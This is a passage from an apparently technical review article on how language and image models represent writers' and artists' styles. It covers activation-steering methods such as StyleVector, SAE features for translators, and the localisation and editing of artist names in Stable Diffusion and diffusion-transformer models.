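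A classifier given only the words of the finished texts scored 37% in cross-validation and 46% on the texts set aside, no better than guessing. The scores may be low because every prompt template appears with both nationalities, so a test text often resembles training texts with the opposite label. Jackson and colleagues also compared grammar and tone sentence by sentence and found no significant differences between the British and Chinese texts.

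Differences did appear at the positions where the probe responded most strongly. For example, hedging words such as "perhaps" made up 3.4% of the British positions and 2.3% of the Chinese ones. In whole sentences, hedges were more common in the Chinese set (8.3%) than in the British set (6.6%), but that difference was not significant. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the model encodes culturally different ways of writing that rarely show in the text.

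The probe may simply be detecting the nationality stated in the prompt. It used activations from the generated words only, but attention can carry the instruction "British" or "Chinese" into those activations, whether or not it affects the writing. Training the probe on one family of prompts and testing it on another gave accuracies above 84% in five of six combinations. This rules out a dependence on one topic, but a probe that detected a copy of the instruction could pass the same test.

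The same problem would arise with a prompt that asks for Virginia Woolf's style. A probe could detect the request at every word of the answer, even if the answer sounded nothing like her. Jackson and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their experiment can't distinguish a stored instruction from a representation that shapes the prose. Steering with the nationality direction from a neutral prompt would test this.

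## Is a writer's style a single direction that can be switched on?

Several groups have run steering tests like this for personal writing style. In the simplest version, they assume that one vector can capture what makes a person's prose recognisable. If so, an engineer could compute one vector per person and reuse it. Researchers have also tried this idea on composers in music models.

### One vector per person

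Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, propose a method of this kind, StyleVector. It needs a collection of texts by one user and the task behind each of them. For a journalist, a task might be an article that needs a headline, and the text would be the headline the journalist wrote. The method has three steps:

1. A general chatbot, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, does each of the user's past tasks without access to the user's version. Its answer should have the same content as the user's text but none of the user's habits.
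2. The model that will do the writing, Llama-2-7B, processes each task followed by the user's text, and then the same task followed by the chatbot's answer. The researchers record the activation at the last token both times and average the differences over all n tasks.
3. When the model writes something new for this user, they add the averaged vector, scaled by a strength α, to one layer at every generated token.

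With x for a task, y for the user's text, ŷ for the chatbot's answer and h for the activation at the last token, the vector is:

```
s = (1/n) Σ_i [ h(x_i, y_i) − h(x_i, ŷ_i) ]
```

This method also takes the difference of averages, but it uses matched pairs. Both texts in a pair respond to the same task, so much of the subject matter should cancel out. In the earlier toy example, the sea author would be compared with a chatbot also writing about the sea.

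Zhang and colleagues compared StyleVector with the unsteered model, retrieval (putting the user's most relevant old texts into the prompt), and a separate LoRA fine-tune for each user. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an output matches what the user wrote in wording and word order.

| Task | Unsteered | Retrieval | LoRA | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
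| Reddit posts | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Paper titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |

StyleVector has the highest score on every task before rounding, though the gain over the unsteered model ranges from almost nothing for abstracts to 26% for paper titles. Each user's vector takes up about 0.01 MB, compared with 17 MB for a LoRA fine-tune. Subtracting the vector (a negative α) lowers scores below those of the unsteered model, and adding too much of it disrupts the text.

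However, ROUGE-L also rewards things that have little to do with personal style. In one example, the task was to write a headline for an article about keeping teenagers safe online. The unsteered model wrote "Set boundaries and rules for internet use", which is more like advice than a headline. A vector that only made the model write headlines would raise the score for every user.

The same example contains better evidence. This user's old headlines often follow a pattern like "Parent Alert: Tips for Keeping Your Children Safe this Summer". The tokens that best match the style vector are the colon, "ips" (from "Tips"), "for", "What" and "Need". With steering, the model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". The researchers then had a GPT model rewrite the old headlines without colons and recomputed the vector. With the new vector, the model wrote "5 Tips to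 Keep Your Teen Safe Online". The colon disappeared as predicted and the subject stayed the same, which is the result the causal test in the first section requires, although this is one headline for one user.

### Different from the chatbot, or different from other people?

StyleVector subtracts the representation of a chatbot's prose from that of a person's prose. The result therefore contains every difference between the person's writing and the chatbot's, including those that nearly all people's writing shares.

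Suppose that activations contain two numbers, the first higher for casual human prose than for chatbot prose, and the second higher for shorter sentences. The chatbot's answers average (1, 1). Anna's texts average (5, 2) and Ben's average (5, 0), so Anna writes shorter sentences than the chatbot and Ben writes longer ones. Their style vectors are (4, 1) and (4, −1). The cosine between these, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is:

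```
(4×4 − 1×1) / (√17 × √17) = 15/17 ≈ 0.88
```

The two vectors are nearly the same, even though Anna's and Ben's sentence lengths differ from the chatbot's in opposite directions. Steering with either one would mostly make the model sound less like a chatbot. Subtracting Ben's average from Anna's would give (0, 2), which represents only sentence length, the one trait on which they differ.

The probing study in the same paper has the same problem. For each user, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama's activations to separate the user's texts from the chatbot's answers to the same tasks. The AUC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random text by the user above a random text by the chatbot, was above 0.85 at every layer and rose with depth. Steering also worked best from about the middle of the network onwards. They conclude that the network encodes user-specific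 style throughout, but a good detector of AI-written text could get the same result without telling users apart. In the toy example, a classifier that used only the first number would separate Anna from the chatbot perfectly but couldn't tell Anna from Ben.

The vectors differ somewhat between users. When Zhang and colleagues grouped them, one group contained people who begin headlines with a number and end them with a note such as "(PHOTOS)". Another contained people who like to break a headline with a dash. These habits could come from the type of article or a publication's house style rather than from the person. All the headlines quoted for the dash group, for example, are about American politics. One test would be to write for Anna using Ben's vector and measure how much worse the result is than with her own. That would show how much of a vector is personal.

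### Splitting a style into aspects

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector may combine several aspects of style, such as word choice, syntax and the organisation of a text. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, build a separate direction for each. They use two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, to rewrite a text in the style of an exemplar, usually a handful of one person's posts joined together.

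They take seven aspects of style from textbooks on rhetoric and composition: tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax, and surface form (capitals, emojis and so on). For each aspect, the model rewrites the exemplar with the opposite value and the same meaning. A funny text becomes serious, for example, or a first-person text moves into the third person. The model does this four times per aspect, and the direction for aspect d is the average difference between the exemplar and the rewrites:

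```
s_d = (1/4) Σ_k [ h(exemplar) − h(rewrite_d,k) ]
```

In this formula h is the activation averaged over all the tokens of a text. The next step is to merge the directions into one vector, because the model still receives a single push at each layer. A plain average would let aspects cancel wherever they disagree. Tran and colleagues instead borrow a method that other researchers developed for merging the weights of several models:

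```
s = Σ_d (R_d + A_d) ⊙ s_d
```

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. R_d gives an aspect more weight in the entries where its values are large compared with those of the other aspects, and A_d gives it more weight if it agrees with them overall. Suppose that in one entry the tone direction has the value 3 and the structure direction has −1. A plain average gives 1. Weighting each value by its share of the total size gives ¾×3 + ¼×(−1) = 2, which is closer to the stronger aspect's value. A search procedure sets the strength α separately for each text, raising it until the output starts to repeat itself or fails to end, and then lowering it.

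It is doubtful that the rewrites change only one aspect at a time. Tran and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 200 rewrites per aspect on how much each had changed in six of the aspects. The first column below gives the share of rewrites in which the intended aspect changed most. The second gives the style score when the model is steered with only that aspect's direction. The style score is the similarity between the output and the exemplar according to StyleCAV, an embedding model that other researchers trained to respond to style and ignore topic. Without steering, the score is −0.196.

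| Aspect | Intended aspect changed most | Style score when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.985 | 0.310 |
| Tone | 0.935 | 0.427 |
| Syntax | 0.870 | 0.333 |
| Perspective | 0.635 | 0.403 |
| Figurative language | 0.505 | 0.463 |
| Structure | 0.255 | 0.399 |

The most precise rewrites don't give the best directions for steering. The vocabulary direction steers worst of the six even though its rewrites isolate vocabulary almost perfectly, while the figurative language direction steers best even though half of its rewrites mainly changed something else. One explanation is that a less precise rewrite removes more of the person's style, so the difference between the original and the rewrite contains more of that style.

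The vector that merges tone, perspective, figurative language and structure scores 0.485, only slightly above the 0.463 for figurative language alone. Merging all the aspects lowers the score to 0.388. So one well-chosen contrast can do nearly as well as merging these four, at least on this measure.

### What the aspects have in common

Tran and colleagues compared the aspect directions in Llama for 15 people. Every pair of directions had a positive cosine, which suggests a large shared component. They removed the first principal component, the single direction that accounts for the most of the set, from each aspect direction. The residuals had on average 63% of the length of the original directions, and 60% of the pairs of residuals pointed against each other. They conclude that a style consists of a shared "authorship backbone" plus residuals that conflict with one another but also contain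 information about the style.

Some of that conflict follows from the arithmetic. Removing what several vectors share leaves roughly their differences from the average, which sum to zero and so can't all point the same way. For six such differences of equal length, the average cosine between pairs must be −1/5, so it is unsurprising that most pairs have negative cosines. The fact that perspective and structure consistently point against syntax and vocabulary is more informative, because the arithmetic doesn't require that pattern.

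The 63% is also easy to misread, because a residual of that length is still shorter than the shared part. The two are at right angles, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem. If a direction has length 1 and its residual has length 0.63, the shared part has length √(1 − 0.63²) ≈ 0.78. The residuals are short for tone and vocabulary (0.36 and 0.37) but longer than the shared part for figurative language, perspective and structure (0.82 to 0.83).

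The best evidence that the residuals matter comes from steering. Tran and colleagues kept the shared component fixed and added the merged residuals with a multiplier λ:

| λ | Style score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.153 |
| −0.5 | 0.192 |
| 0 (shared component only) | 0.267 |
| 0.25 | 0.294 |
| 0.5 | 0.310 |
| 0.75 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.339 |
| 1.5 | 0.359 |

Adding residuals also makes the vector longer, so part of the rise between 0 and 1.5 could come from the added length alone. Comparing −1 with 1 largely avoids this problem, because those two vectors should be about equally long. The score is 0.153 with the residuals reversed and 0.339 with the correct sign, so the direction of the residuals carries information about the target style.

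On their own, though, the residuals have very little effect. At the same steering strength they score −0.166, compared with −0.196 without steering. The shared component alone raises the score to 0.267, and the residuals add at most about another 0.09, so a single direction accounts for most of the increase in this experiment.

It is less clear what that direction represents. Every aspect direction subtracts Llama's rewrites from the same human-written exemplar, so all of them include the difference between human prose and Llama's, just as every StyleVector includes the difference between human and chatbot prose. Tran and colleagues concede that the backbone "could partly reflect the properties of the variant generator itself", and suggest repeating the analysis with other generators.

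Comparing the backbones of different people would help even more. If all 15 pointed nearly the same way, the shared component would be a direction for sounding unlike Llama, not for authorship. Tran and colleagues compute a backbone for each person but report only averages over the 15 people and don't compare the backbones with each other. Their closest test checks whether an aspect direction gives a higher score to new text by the target author than to text by someone else. Most aspects do this best in the middle layers. This suggests the directions hold some information about the individual, but each direction contains both the backbone and a residual, and the information could be in either.

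### Do several aspects beat one vector?

Tran and colleagues also tested StyleVector on their own task, along with an older steering method by Kai Konen and colleagues that contrasts the target style with other styles rather than with neutral prose. These style scores are on a different scale, from 0 to 1.

| Texts | Model | Target minus other styles | Target minus neutral prose | Merged aspects |
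|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Llama | 0.502 | 0.552 | 0.676 |
| Reddit comments | Qwen | 0.512 | 0.655 | 0.678 |
| Tweets | Llama | 0.487 | 0.567 | 0.763 |
| Tweets | Qwen | 0.503 | 0.737 | 0.756 |
| Longer posts | Llama | 0.646 | 0.621 | 0.640 |
| Longer posts | Qwen | 0.648 | 0.701 | 0.715 |

Merging aspects helps a lot on short texts with Llama, but with Qwen its advantage over a single neutral contrast is only about 0.02 on all three kinds of text. The evidence against a single direction therefore depends heavily on the model, and perhaps on how well that model writes the contrasting texts.

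Contrasting the target with other styles does worst on short texts, which is surprising because this comparison should isolate an individual's style. The score may rise whenever an output sounds like a casual person, which a contrast with machine prose encourages more than a contrast with other people's writing does. Another weakness of style scores is that simple prompting does best on most of them, mainly by copying the exemplar's wording.

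In a separate comparison, human judges preferred the aspect method to TinyStyler, a small model trained specifically for style transfer. On 70 Reddit examples with three judgments each, they chose the aspect method 114 times and TinyStyler 71 times, with 25 ties. Excluding ties, the aspect method won 62% of the time. GPT-4.1's judgments also favored it, by larger margins on tweets and longer posts. The comparison shows that aspect steering produces decent imitations, but it didn't include a single-vector method, so it doesn't show whether splitting a style into aspects is the reason.

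Some of the outputs read like caricatures. In one source comment, the commenter argues that the footballer Wayne Rooney is not for sale because his manager still sees a role for him. The steered version misspells Rooney's name, leaves out the manager and ends "lol no u r soooo wrong lol". The exemplar does contain "lol" and missing apostrophes, but the result is hard to recognize as one particular person's writing.

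### Two translators of the same novel

Literary translation offers a much better comparison, because two people have written the same content. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used seven novels, each from a different language and each with two professional translations into English. For example, one translator of *Pinocchio* wrote "The salt water must have done it", and the other wrote "It must have been the effect of sea-water".

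For each novel, the researchers trained a classifier to decide whether a paragraph came from the first translator, the second translator or a machine. Accuracy averaged 86%, ranging from 77% for the Japanese novel to 99% for the Chinese one. Subject matter can't explain these results, but when each translation was written or how each translator spells the characters' names might.

To steer a model towards one translator, they used features from existing SAEs. They gave the model 20 source passages with that translator's version and the same passages with the model's own translation, and recorded which features were active at the end of each prompt. They ranked the features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's strength reveals about whether the prompt contained the translator's version or the model's, and selected 40. During generation, they raised the features associated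 with the translator and lowered those associated with machine output, moving each towards its average value in the examples. A multiplier, α, set the overall strength of these changes.

For each method, the table gives the classifier's probability that the output is by either human translator, followed by its probability that the output is by the intended one. ReFT, in the fourth row, uses the same 20 examples to train a small change to the activations.

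| Method | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to translate | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.08 | 0.24 / 0.08 |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.58 / 0.32 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.27 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.55 / 0.36 |
| ReFT | 0.31 / 0.22 | 0.46 / 0.34 | 0.53 / 0.38 |
| SAE features | 0.39 / 0.27 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.31 |

SAE steering does about as well as putting 20 examples in the prompt, and an automatic measure of translation quality stays about the same. The probability of the intended translator is still only about 0.3 in every case.

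Dividing the second figure by the first gives a rough idea of how specific the steering is to one translator. If steering made the output sound human without favouring either translator, this ratio would average 50%. With SAE features it is 69% for Gemma 2B and 72% for Gemma 9B, so those models do move towards the right translator. For Llama it is only 53%, barely better than an even split. The mean-difference vector is more specific in all three models, with ratios of 65–81%. These ratios are approximate, since the plain request should give exactly half but gives a third for Llama.

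In an earlier version of the paper, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025) also looked for features that distinguish the two translators from each other, rather than from the machine, a contrast that StyleVector lacks. The probability of the intended translator hardly changed, staying at 0.27 for Gemma 2B and rising from 0.33 to 0.35 for Gemma 9B and from 0.31 to 0.33 for Llama. Perhaps the contrast with machine output already captures most of the information about an individual that can be found with these SAEs.

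The paper's probes, by contrast, only separate human from machine. At the last token of the prompt, before translation begins, a probe could predict with about 95% accuracy whether the output would look human or machine-made. Probes on the middle layers of the network worked best. The same probe gave human style an average probability of 0.94 when SAE steering turned a machine-like translation into a human-like one, and 0.07 when steering failed. Scalena and colleagues take this as a sign that examples and steering change the activations in similar ways. This result doesn't show that the model has a separate representation for each translator.

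The classifier can also be fooled. When the researchers raised α to 150, it scored some outputs as almost certainly human, although the text was mostly nonsense. The main results use α = 5, which preserves quality, but even then a higher score might not mean that a reader would recognise the translator.

A set of 40 shared features, some raised and others lowered, resembles a style profile. Scalena and colleagues didn't investigate the features individually, so what they represent is unknown. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) also uses SAEs to separate a user's stylistic features from the rest of the activation, which extends the approach to everyday writing such as emails.

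### Features in models trained on novels

A small model trained on a few known writers seems like a good place to look for author features. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained an eight-layer model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters, then trained an SAE on each layer. The model learned the period's sentence structures and dialogue, though its longer passages make little sense.

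The researchers studied social themes rather than authors. They wrote 665 short prompts, labelled them with eleven concepts such as marriage, wealth and duty, and checked which features fired on each concept. The number of selective features grew from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh. The clearest one responds to male characters. Many others combine two themes, and marriage connects strongly to wealth and society but only weakly to love.

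These features represent what the novels are about. Since all ten authors wrote about marriage and money, the features are probably little help in identifying who wrote a passage. The model would still suit a search for features that represent authors, because its entire training set is known. A researcher could run unseen passages by each woman through the same SAEs and check whether any features, or combinations of features, activate consistently for one author across several books. That would work for Austen, who wrote six novels, but not for Emily Brontë, who wrote one.

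Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*. They trained a model on about 6,000 public-domain books to expand a prompt into a plan and the plan into the original text of a book. They too used SAE features to examine the model, but looked for features of narrative structure. Neither study shows whether a model trained only on novels develops a separate feature for each novelist.

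### Fine-tuning on Marcus Aurelius

Another way to look for a style is to add it to a model and see what changes. Blackwell's newsletter post *The Pattern Holds* describes a model fine-tuned with LoRA on the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. Blackwell trained SAEs on the activations and sorted the features by whether they fire only in the fine-tuned model, only in the original, or in both. The features unique to the fine-tuned model are the obvious candidates for the new style.

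At layer 22 of 28, 13 of the 15 interpretable features had almost no effect when Blackwell intervened on them one at a time. At layer 16, 4 of 6 had a measurable effect. So the finding that these features are mostly inert holds only at layer 22.

Groups of shared features had much larger effects than single features. At layer 16, the largest effect of any single feature on any passage was 0.207, compared with 1.449 for a group of 81 shared features. Blackwell concludes that the group is the right unit of analysis. However, the group has 81 times as many features and only seven times the effect, so each feature in it contributes less on average than the strongest single feature. A fairer test would compare the group with random groups of the same size.

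The groups may reflect subject matter rather than style. Blackwell describes them as responding to passages on death and impermanence, on virtue as the only good, or on exemplary figures such as Cato. These are Stoic subjects, and the analysis does not separate them from the emperor's manner of writing.

Blackwell's second experiment expands to twelve styles, such as legal boilerplate, old-money luxury and Southern hospitality, using 1,200 synthetic pieces of advertising copy in a single fine-tune. The shared features sorted into broader families of register rather than one group per style. The largest family, with 134 features, covers warm and narrative styles, and another, with 107, covers formal and declarative ones. Some styles draw on more than one family, such as Hollywood glamour, which uses both of these.

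A few styles did come closer to having their own features. One group of eight features, all unique to the fine-tuned model, fired on all 100 pieces of whimsical children's copy and on only 13 others. But another group unique to that model was just as tightly coordinated and had practically no effect on the output.

We would expect this pattern if most styles combine shared traits and only the most extreme have their own features. The evidence is thin, though, because the groups overlap heavily by standard clustering measures, and the advertising SAE had 12,000 dictionary entries but only 2,400 training examples, so some of its features may describe individual passages. A second SAE would help show whether the families are stable.

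### Neurons that respond to Melville

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports a more extreme gap between responding to a style and producing it. The study compared the activity of neurons in GPT-2 on Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" and on an imitation by GPT-4, and found neurons that were more active on Melville. Switching off 50 of the most discriminating ones in a single layer raised the style score of the model's writing from 0.793 to 0.997, when it should have made the writing less literary.

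The study is too unreliable to be more than a caution, though. Its text gives the largest difference between Melville and the imitation as 1.4 standard deviations, but its tables list one of 3.12. It also reports 156 overlapping segments from a story that should yield about 50 at the stated segment length. The style score combines only short words, sentence length and commas, so a higher score doesn't mean the prose is closer to Melville's. In the sample output without intervention, GPT-2 repeats a long stretch of the story's opening almost word for word, and another text could easily score higher while containing less of Melville's writing.

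## Where in an image model does an artist's name take effect?

Steering a language model towards a person's style usually starts from samples of that person's writing, whereas a text-to-image model normally gets only a name. The name enters the model at a known point, which makes it somewhat easier to find where it takes effect. Researchers can follow the name from that point, or replace it partway through and see whether the picture changes.

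Given the prompt "a harbour in the style of Claude Monet", the text encoder turns each token into a list of numbers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use an encoder from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In this encoder, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the last token of the name can carry information about the whole name.

These lists then go to the denoiser. In older models the denoiser is a UNet, a network that compresses the picture through a series of "down" blocks and expands it again through "up" blocks. The prompt enters through the cross-attention layers. For region i of the picture and token j of the prompt, such a layer computes:

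```
weight_ij = softmax_j( q_i · k_j / √d )
output_i  = Σ_j weight_ij v_j
```

The layer computes the query q_i from the region, and the key k_j and value v_j from the token, using a separate learned matrix for each. The softmax makes each region's weights add up to 1. The length of each key is d. Roughly, the keys determine how much each region takes from "Monet", and the values determine what it takes. Self-attention layers then exchange information between regions, so whatever the name adds at one layer can spread across the image.

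### Causal tracing in early Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted a method that other researchers had used to find factual knowledge in language models. Causal tracing compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model gets a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and paints accordingly.
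2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the numbers for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
3. In the restored run, they keep the corrupted name but copy one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

A layer counts as causal if the style comes back. CLIP-Score, which rates how well an image matches a caption, measures the style's return, with a cut-off based on human ratings. The prompts combined 80 everyday objects with the styles of six artists and the Baroque.

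In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the artist's name, restored the style. It also restored objects, colours and actions, so it doesn't specialise in style.

The result was less clear-cut in the denoiser, where many layers could restore the style. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. Cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, mattered little.

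The method may explain this odd result. The copied activations come from a run in which the picture is already turning into a Van Gogh, so a self-attention layer could restore the style just by passing on parts of that picture. Basu, Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the entire prompt, and copying activations from certain layers still restored something close to the original image. Causal tracing in the denoiser therefore finds layers that carry the style, which may not be the layers where the name takes effect.

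The result for the text encoder has better support because the researchers also edited the encoder's layers. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, takes less than a second to change one matrix so that "Van Gogh" produces roughly what "painting" used to produce. Editing the first self-attention layer removed styles, but editing any of the other eleven did not.

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, a largely overlapping team (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found this single location again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SD-XL, a larger successor, or in DeepFloyd, another open-source image model. SD-XL combines two CLIP-type encoders, so restoring a layer in one may not be enough while the other still supplies a corrupted name. DeepFloyd uses T5, a Google text encoder in which tokens take in information from both earlier and later tokens. Tracing the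 denoisers didn't help much either, since about 5% of SD-XL's layers were causal and DeepFloyd had no strong causal layers.

### Withholding the name from a few layers

The team's replacement method, LocoGen, gives most cross-attention layers the full prompt, "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and gives a few adjacent layers a prompt that asks only for a painting. If the picture then loses Van Gogh's style, those few layers control that style.

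LocoGen tests every group of m adjacent layers on many prompts and picks the group whose images match the original prompt worst. It uses the smallest m for which some group passes a threshold. Testing only adjacent layers keeps the search manageable. SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers can form 54,740 groups of three, but only 68 of these consist of adjacent layers.

The table gives the first layer of the controlling group for each kind of content. "Facts" are things like who the British monarch is. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

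| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

The groups that control style contain only two or three layers. Five people compared 132 pairs of images, with and without the intervention, and 92.58% of their judgments confirmed the expected change. OpenJourney has the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5 despite its extra training, which suggests that the locations depend mostly on the architecture. DeepFloyd is again the exception, because its locations change with the prompt. For example, layer 6 controls how it depicts the British monarch, while layer 12 controls how it depicts the US president.

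Cross-attention can matter a lot here and little in causal tracing because the two methods test different things. Causal tracing tests whether a layer is enough to produce the style on its own, while withholding the name from a layer tests whether the style survives without that layer's contribution. Suppose that two cross-attention layers each push the picture towards Van Gogh with a strength of 3, and that the style becomes visible at 5. Restoring one layer in a corrupted run gives only 3, so causal tracing detects no effect. Withholding the name from one layer in a normal run also leaves 3, so the style disappears.

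A separate study of Stable Diffusion 1.5 points to the same part of the network. *StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) combined five objects with 30 artists' names and measured how strongly each of the 16 cross-attention layers responded to the object and to the name. The middle layers responded more strongly to the name, and the gap was largest in the first up block that has cross-attention. LocoGen's layer 8 is also in that block, if both papers number the layers in the order the image passes through them. The *StyleProtect* evidence is only correlational, but the agreement makes it less likely that LocoGen's result is an artifact of its scoring.

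### Editing those layers

If a few layers control the style, changing their weights should remove it permanently. LocoEdit does this to the key and value matrices of the layers that LocoGen finds. For each matrix it solves:

```
minimise over W:  ‖X_orig W − X_target Ŵ‖² + λ‖W − Ŵ‖²
```

Here Ŵ is the existing matrix and W is the new one. X_orig holds the encoder's output for the last token of the name in a set of prompts, and X_target holds the corresponding output for prompts without the artist. The first term makes W map "Van Gogh" to the key or value that Ŵ produces for "painting", and the second keeps W close to Ŵ.

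With single numbers instead of matrices, let "Van Gogh" be 2, "painting" be 1, Ŵ be 3 and λ be 1. Before the edit, "Van Gogh" gives 2 × 3 = 6 and "painting" gives 3. The best new value is W = 1.8, so "Van Gogh" now gives 3.6. This is much closer to 3, the original output of "painting", but doesn't reach it because of the penalty for changing the matrix. The edit also changes the output for every other input that resembles "Van Gogh", and a later section covers the effect on other artists.

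LocoEdit reduced the match with the artist's style most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, and less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL. It failed in DeepFloyd. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute the failure to DeepFloyd's T5 text encoder, which spreads information about the name over tokens that the edit doesn't change. Knowing which layers the name acts in is evidently not enough to remove its effect if information about the name also reaches those layers through other tokens.

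### Scoring the blocks of a diffusion transformer

Many newer image models replace the UNet with a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar blocks built around attention. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested three of these models. PixArt-α has 28 blocks and takes in the prompt through cross-attention. SANA has 10 and uses a small language model as its text encoder. FLUX has 57 and updates its representations of the prompt and the image together, using attention to connect them.

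Zarei and colleagues did not try every group of blocks. They first scored each block by how much the artist's name adds to the picture there. For token j and region i, the score is:

```
cont_ij = ‖ Σ_h attn_ij^h v_j^h W_o^h ‖
```

The sum runs over the block's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. For each head, attn is the attention weight, v is the token's value, and W_o is the matrix that converts the result into an update to the picture. The score is the length of the combined update. It is more informative than the attention weight alone because it also accounts for the size of the converted value. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a converted value of length 0.1 contributes 0.05, which is less than the 0.2 contributed by a token with a weight of 0.1 and a converted value of length 2.

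The researchers averaged these scores over image regions, then over prompts and random starting points, and ranked the blocks. To check the ranking, they generated the images again, giving the top K blocks a neutral prompt, such as one with "a painting" in place of the artist's style. In PixArt-α, they only had to swap the input to cross-attention. For FLUX, they ran the model on the original and neutral prompts and replaced the original prompt's activations in the selected blocks with those from the neutral run.

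The test covered 1,108 artists from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia, as well as celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. SANA concentrated its knowledge of these subjects in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely.

Zarei and colleagues used Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD) to judge whether a style was still present. CSD is a network that other researchers trained to give similar descriptions to images in similar styles. Zarei and colleagues consider CLIP less reliable for style, which is a reason for some caution about LocoGen's CLIP-based results.

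In PixArt-α, withholding the name from four blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about twelve.

The effect looks weaker in the averages than in these counts. With six blocks chosen by attention score, the average CSD score fell from 0.848 to 0.778. The team also tried all 28 windows of six adjacent blocks, and the best window lowered the score to 0.767. Choosing by attention score therefore achieved 86% of the reduction that direct testing did, with about one twenty-eighth of the work. But it did not find the best six blocks, since even a search limited to adjacent blocks found a better set.

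### Why Van Gogh might need more blocks than Picasso

Zarei and colleagues suspected that the number of blocks depends on the kind of style. They grouped artists by how many blocks each one needed and used GPT-4o to look for what the artists in each group had in common. According to its output, abstract, simple styles needed few blocks and detailed, textured ones needed many. The group that needed few includes Patrick Caulfield, who painted flat areas of colour with black outlines, and the light artist James Turrell, while Monet and Van Gogh are in the group that needed many.

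This is weak evidence because GPT-4o was given the groups before proposing a pattern, and a language model can produce a plausible theme for almost any list of painters. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would need a dataset with detailed descriptions of each artist's style.

Another possibility is that some names affect the picture more strongly. Suppose that all 28 blocks contribute equally and that the style is visible while their total is above 16. If one artist's name contributes 1 per block, the style disappears once the name is removed from twelve blocks. If another artist's name contributes 0.7 per block, removing it from six is enough. The second style would look more localised, although the model spreads both equally widely. The same reasoning applies to the 80%, because the model surely reproduces some of the 1,108 artists' styles only faintly, and a faint style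 disappears after the name is removed from relatively few blocks. Comparing artists whose styles the unaltered model reproduces equally well would help separate these explanations.

### The name has to arrive early

A name's effect also depends on when during generation it is added to the prompt. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) started images with a neutral prompt, switched partway through to one containing an extra concept, and used a vision-language model to check whether the concept appeared in the result. They tested five models, including SD-XL, PixArt-α and FLUX.

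In this experiment, style had to be introduced early in the process, as did weather, season and colour, while age and gender could still change midway through. The styles tested were broad ones such as "sketch" and "painting", which affect the whole image, and this may explain why style had to come early even though fine texture forms late. The same method could test whether an artist's brushwork can still change after the image is established as a painting.

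### The cow of Rembrandt

So far "style" has meant whatever disappears when the model isn't given the artist's name, which can include a good deal of subject matter. *The Cow of Rembrandt* (Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti, 2025) examines which parts of a picture depend on the artist's name and which on the subject. It uses images generated with SD-XL from 16,000 prompts, which combine 80 objects, 50 styles (23 artists and 27 movements) and four ways of wording the request.

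For each word, they added up the cross-attention weights over all steps, layers and heads to make a heatmap of the picture, and kept the regions above a threshold. They then measured how far the region for the subject overlaps with the region for the style, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the shared area divided by the total area that the two cover. Words in a prompt often attend to similar places anyway, so they compared this with a baseline, the average overlap between either of these words and the rest of the prompt:

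```
Δ = baseline IoU − IoU(subject, style)
```

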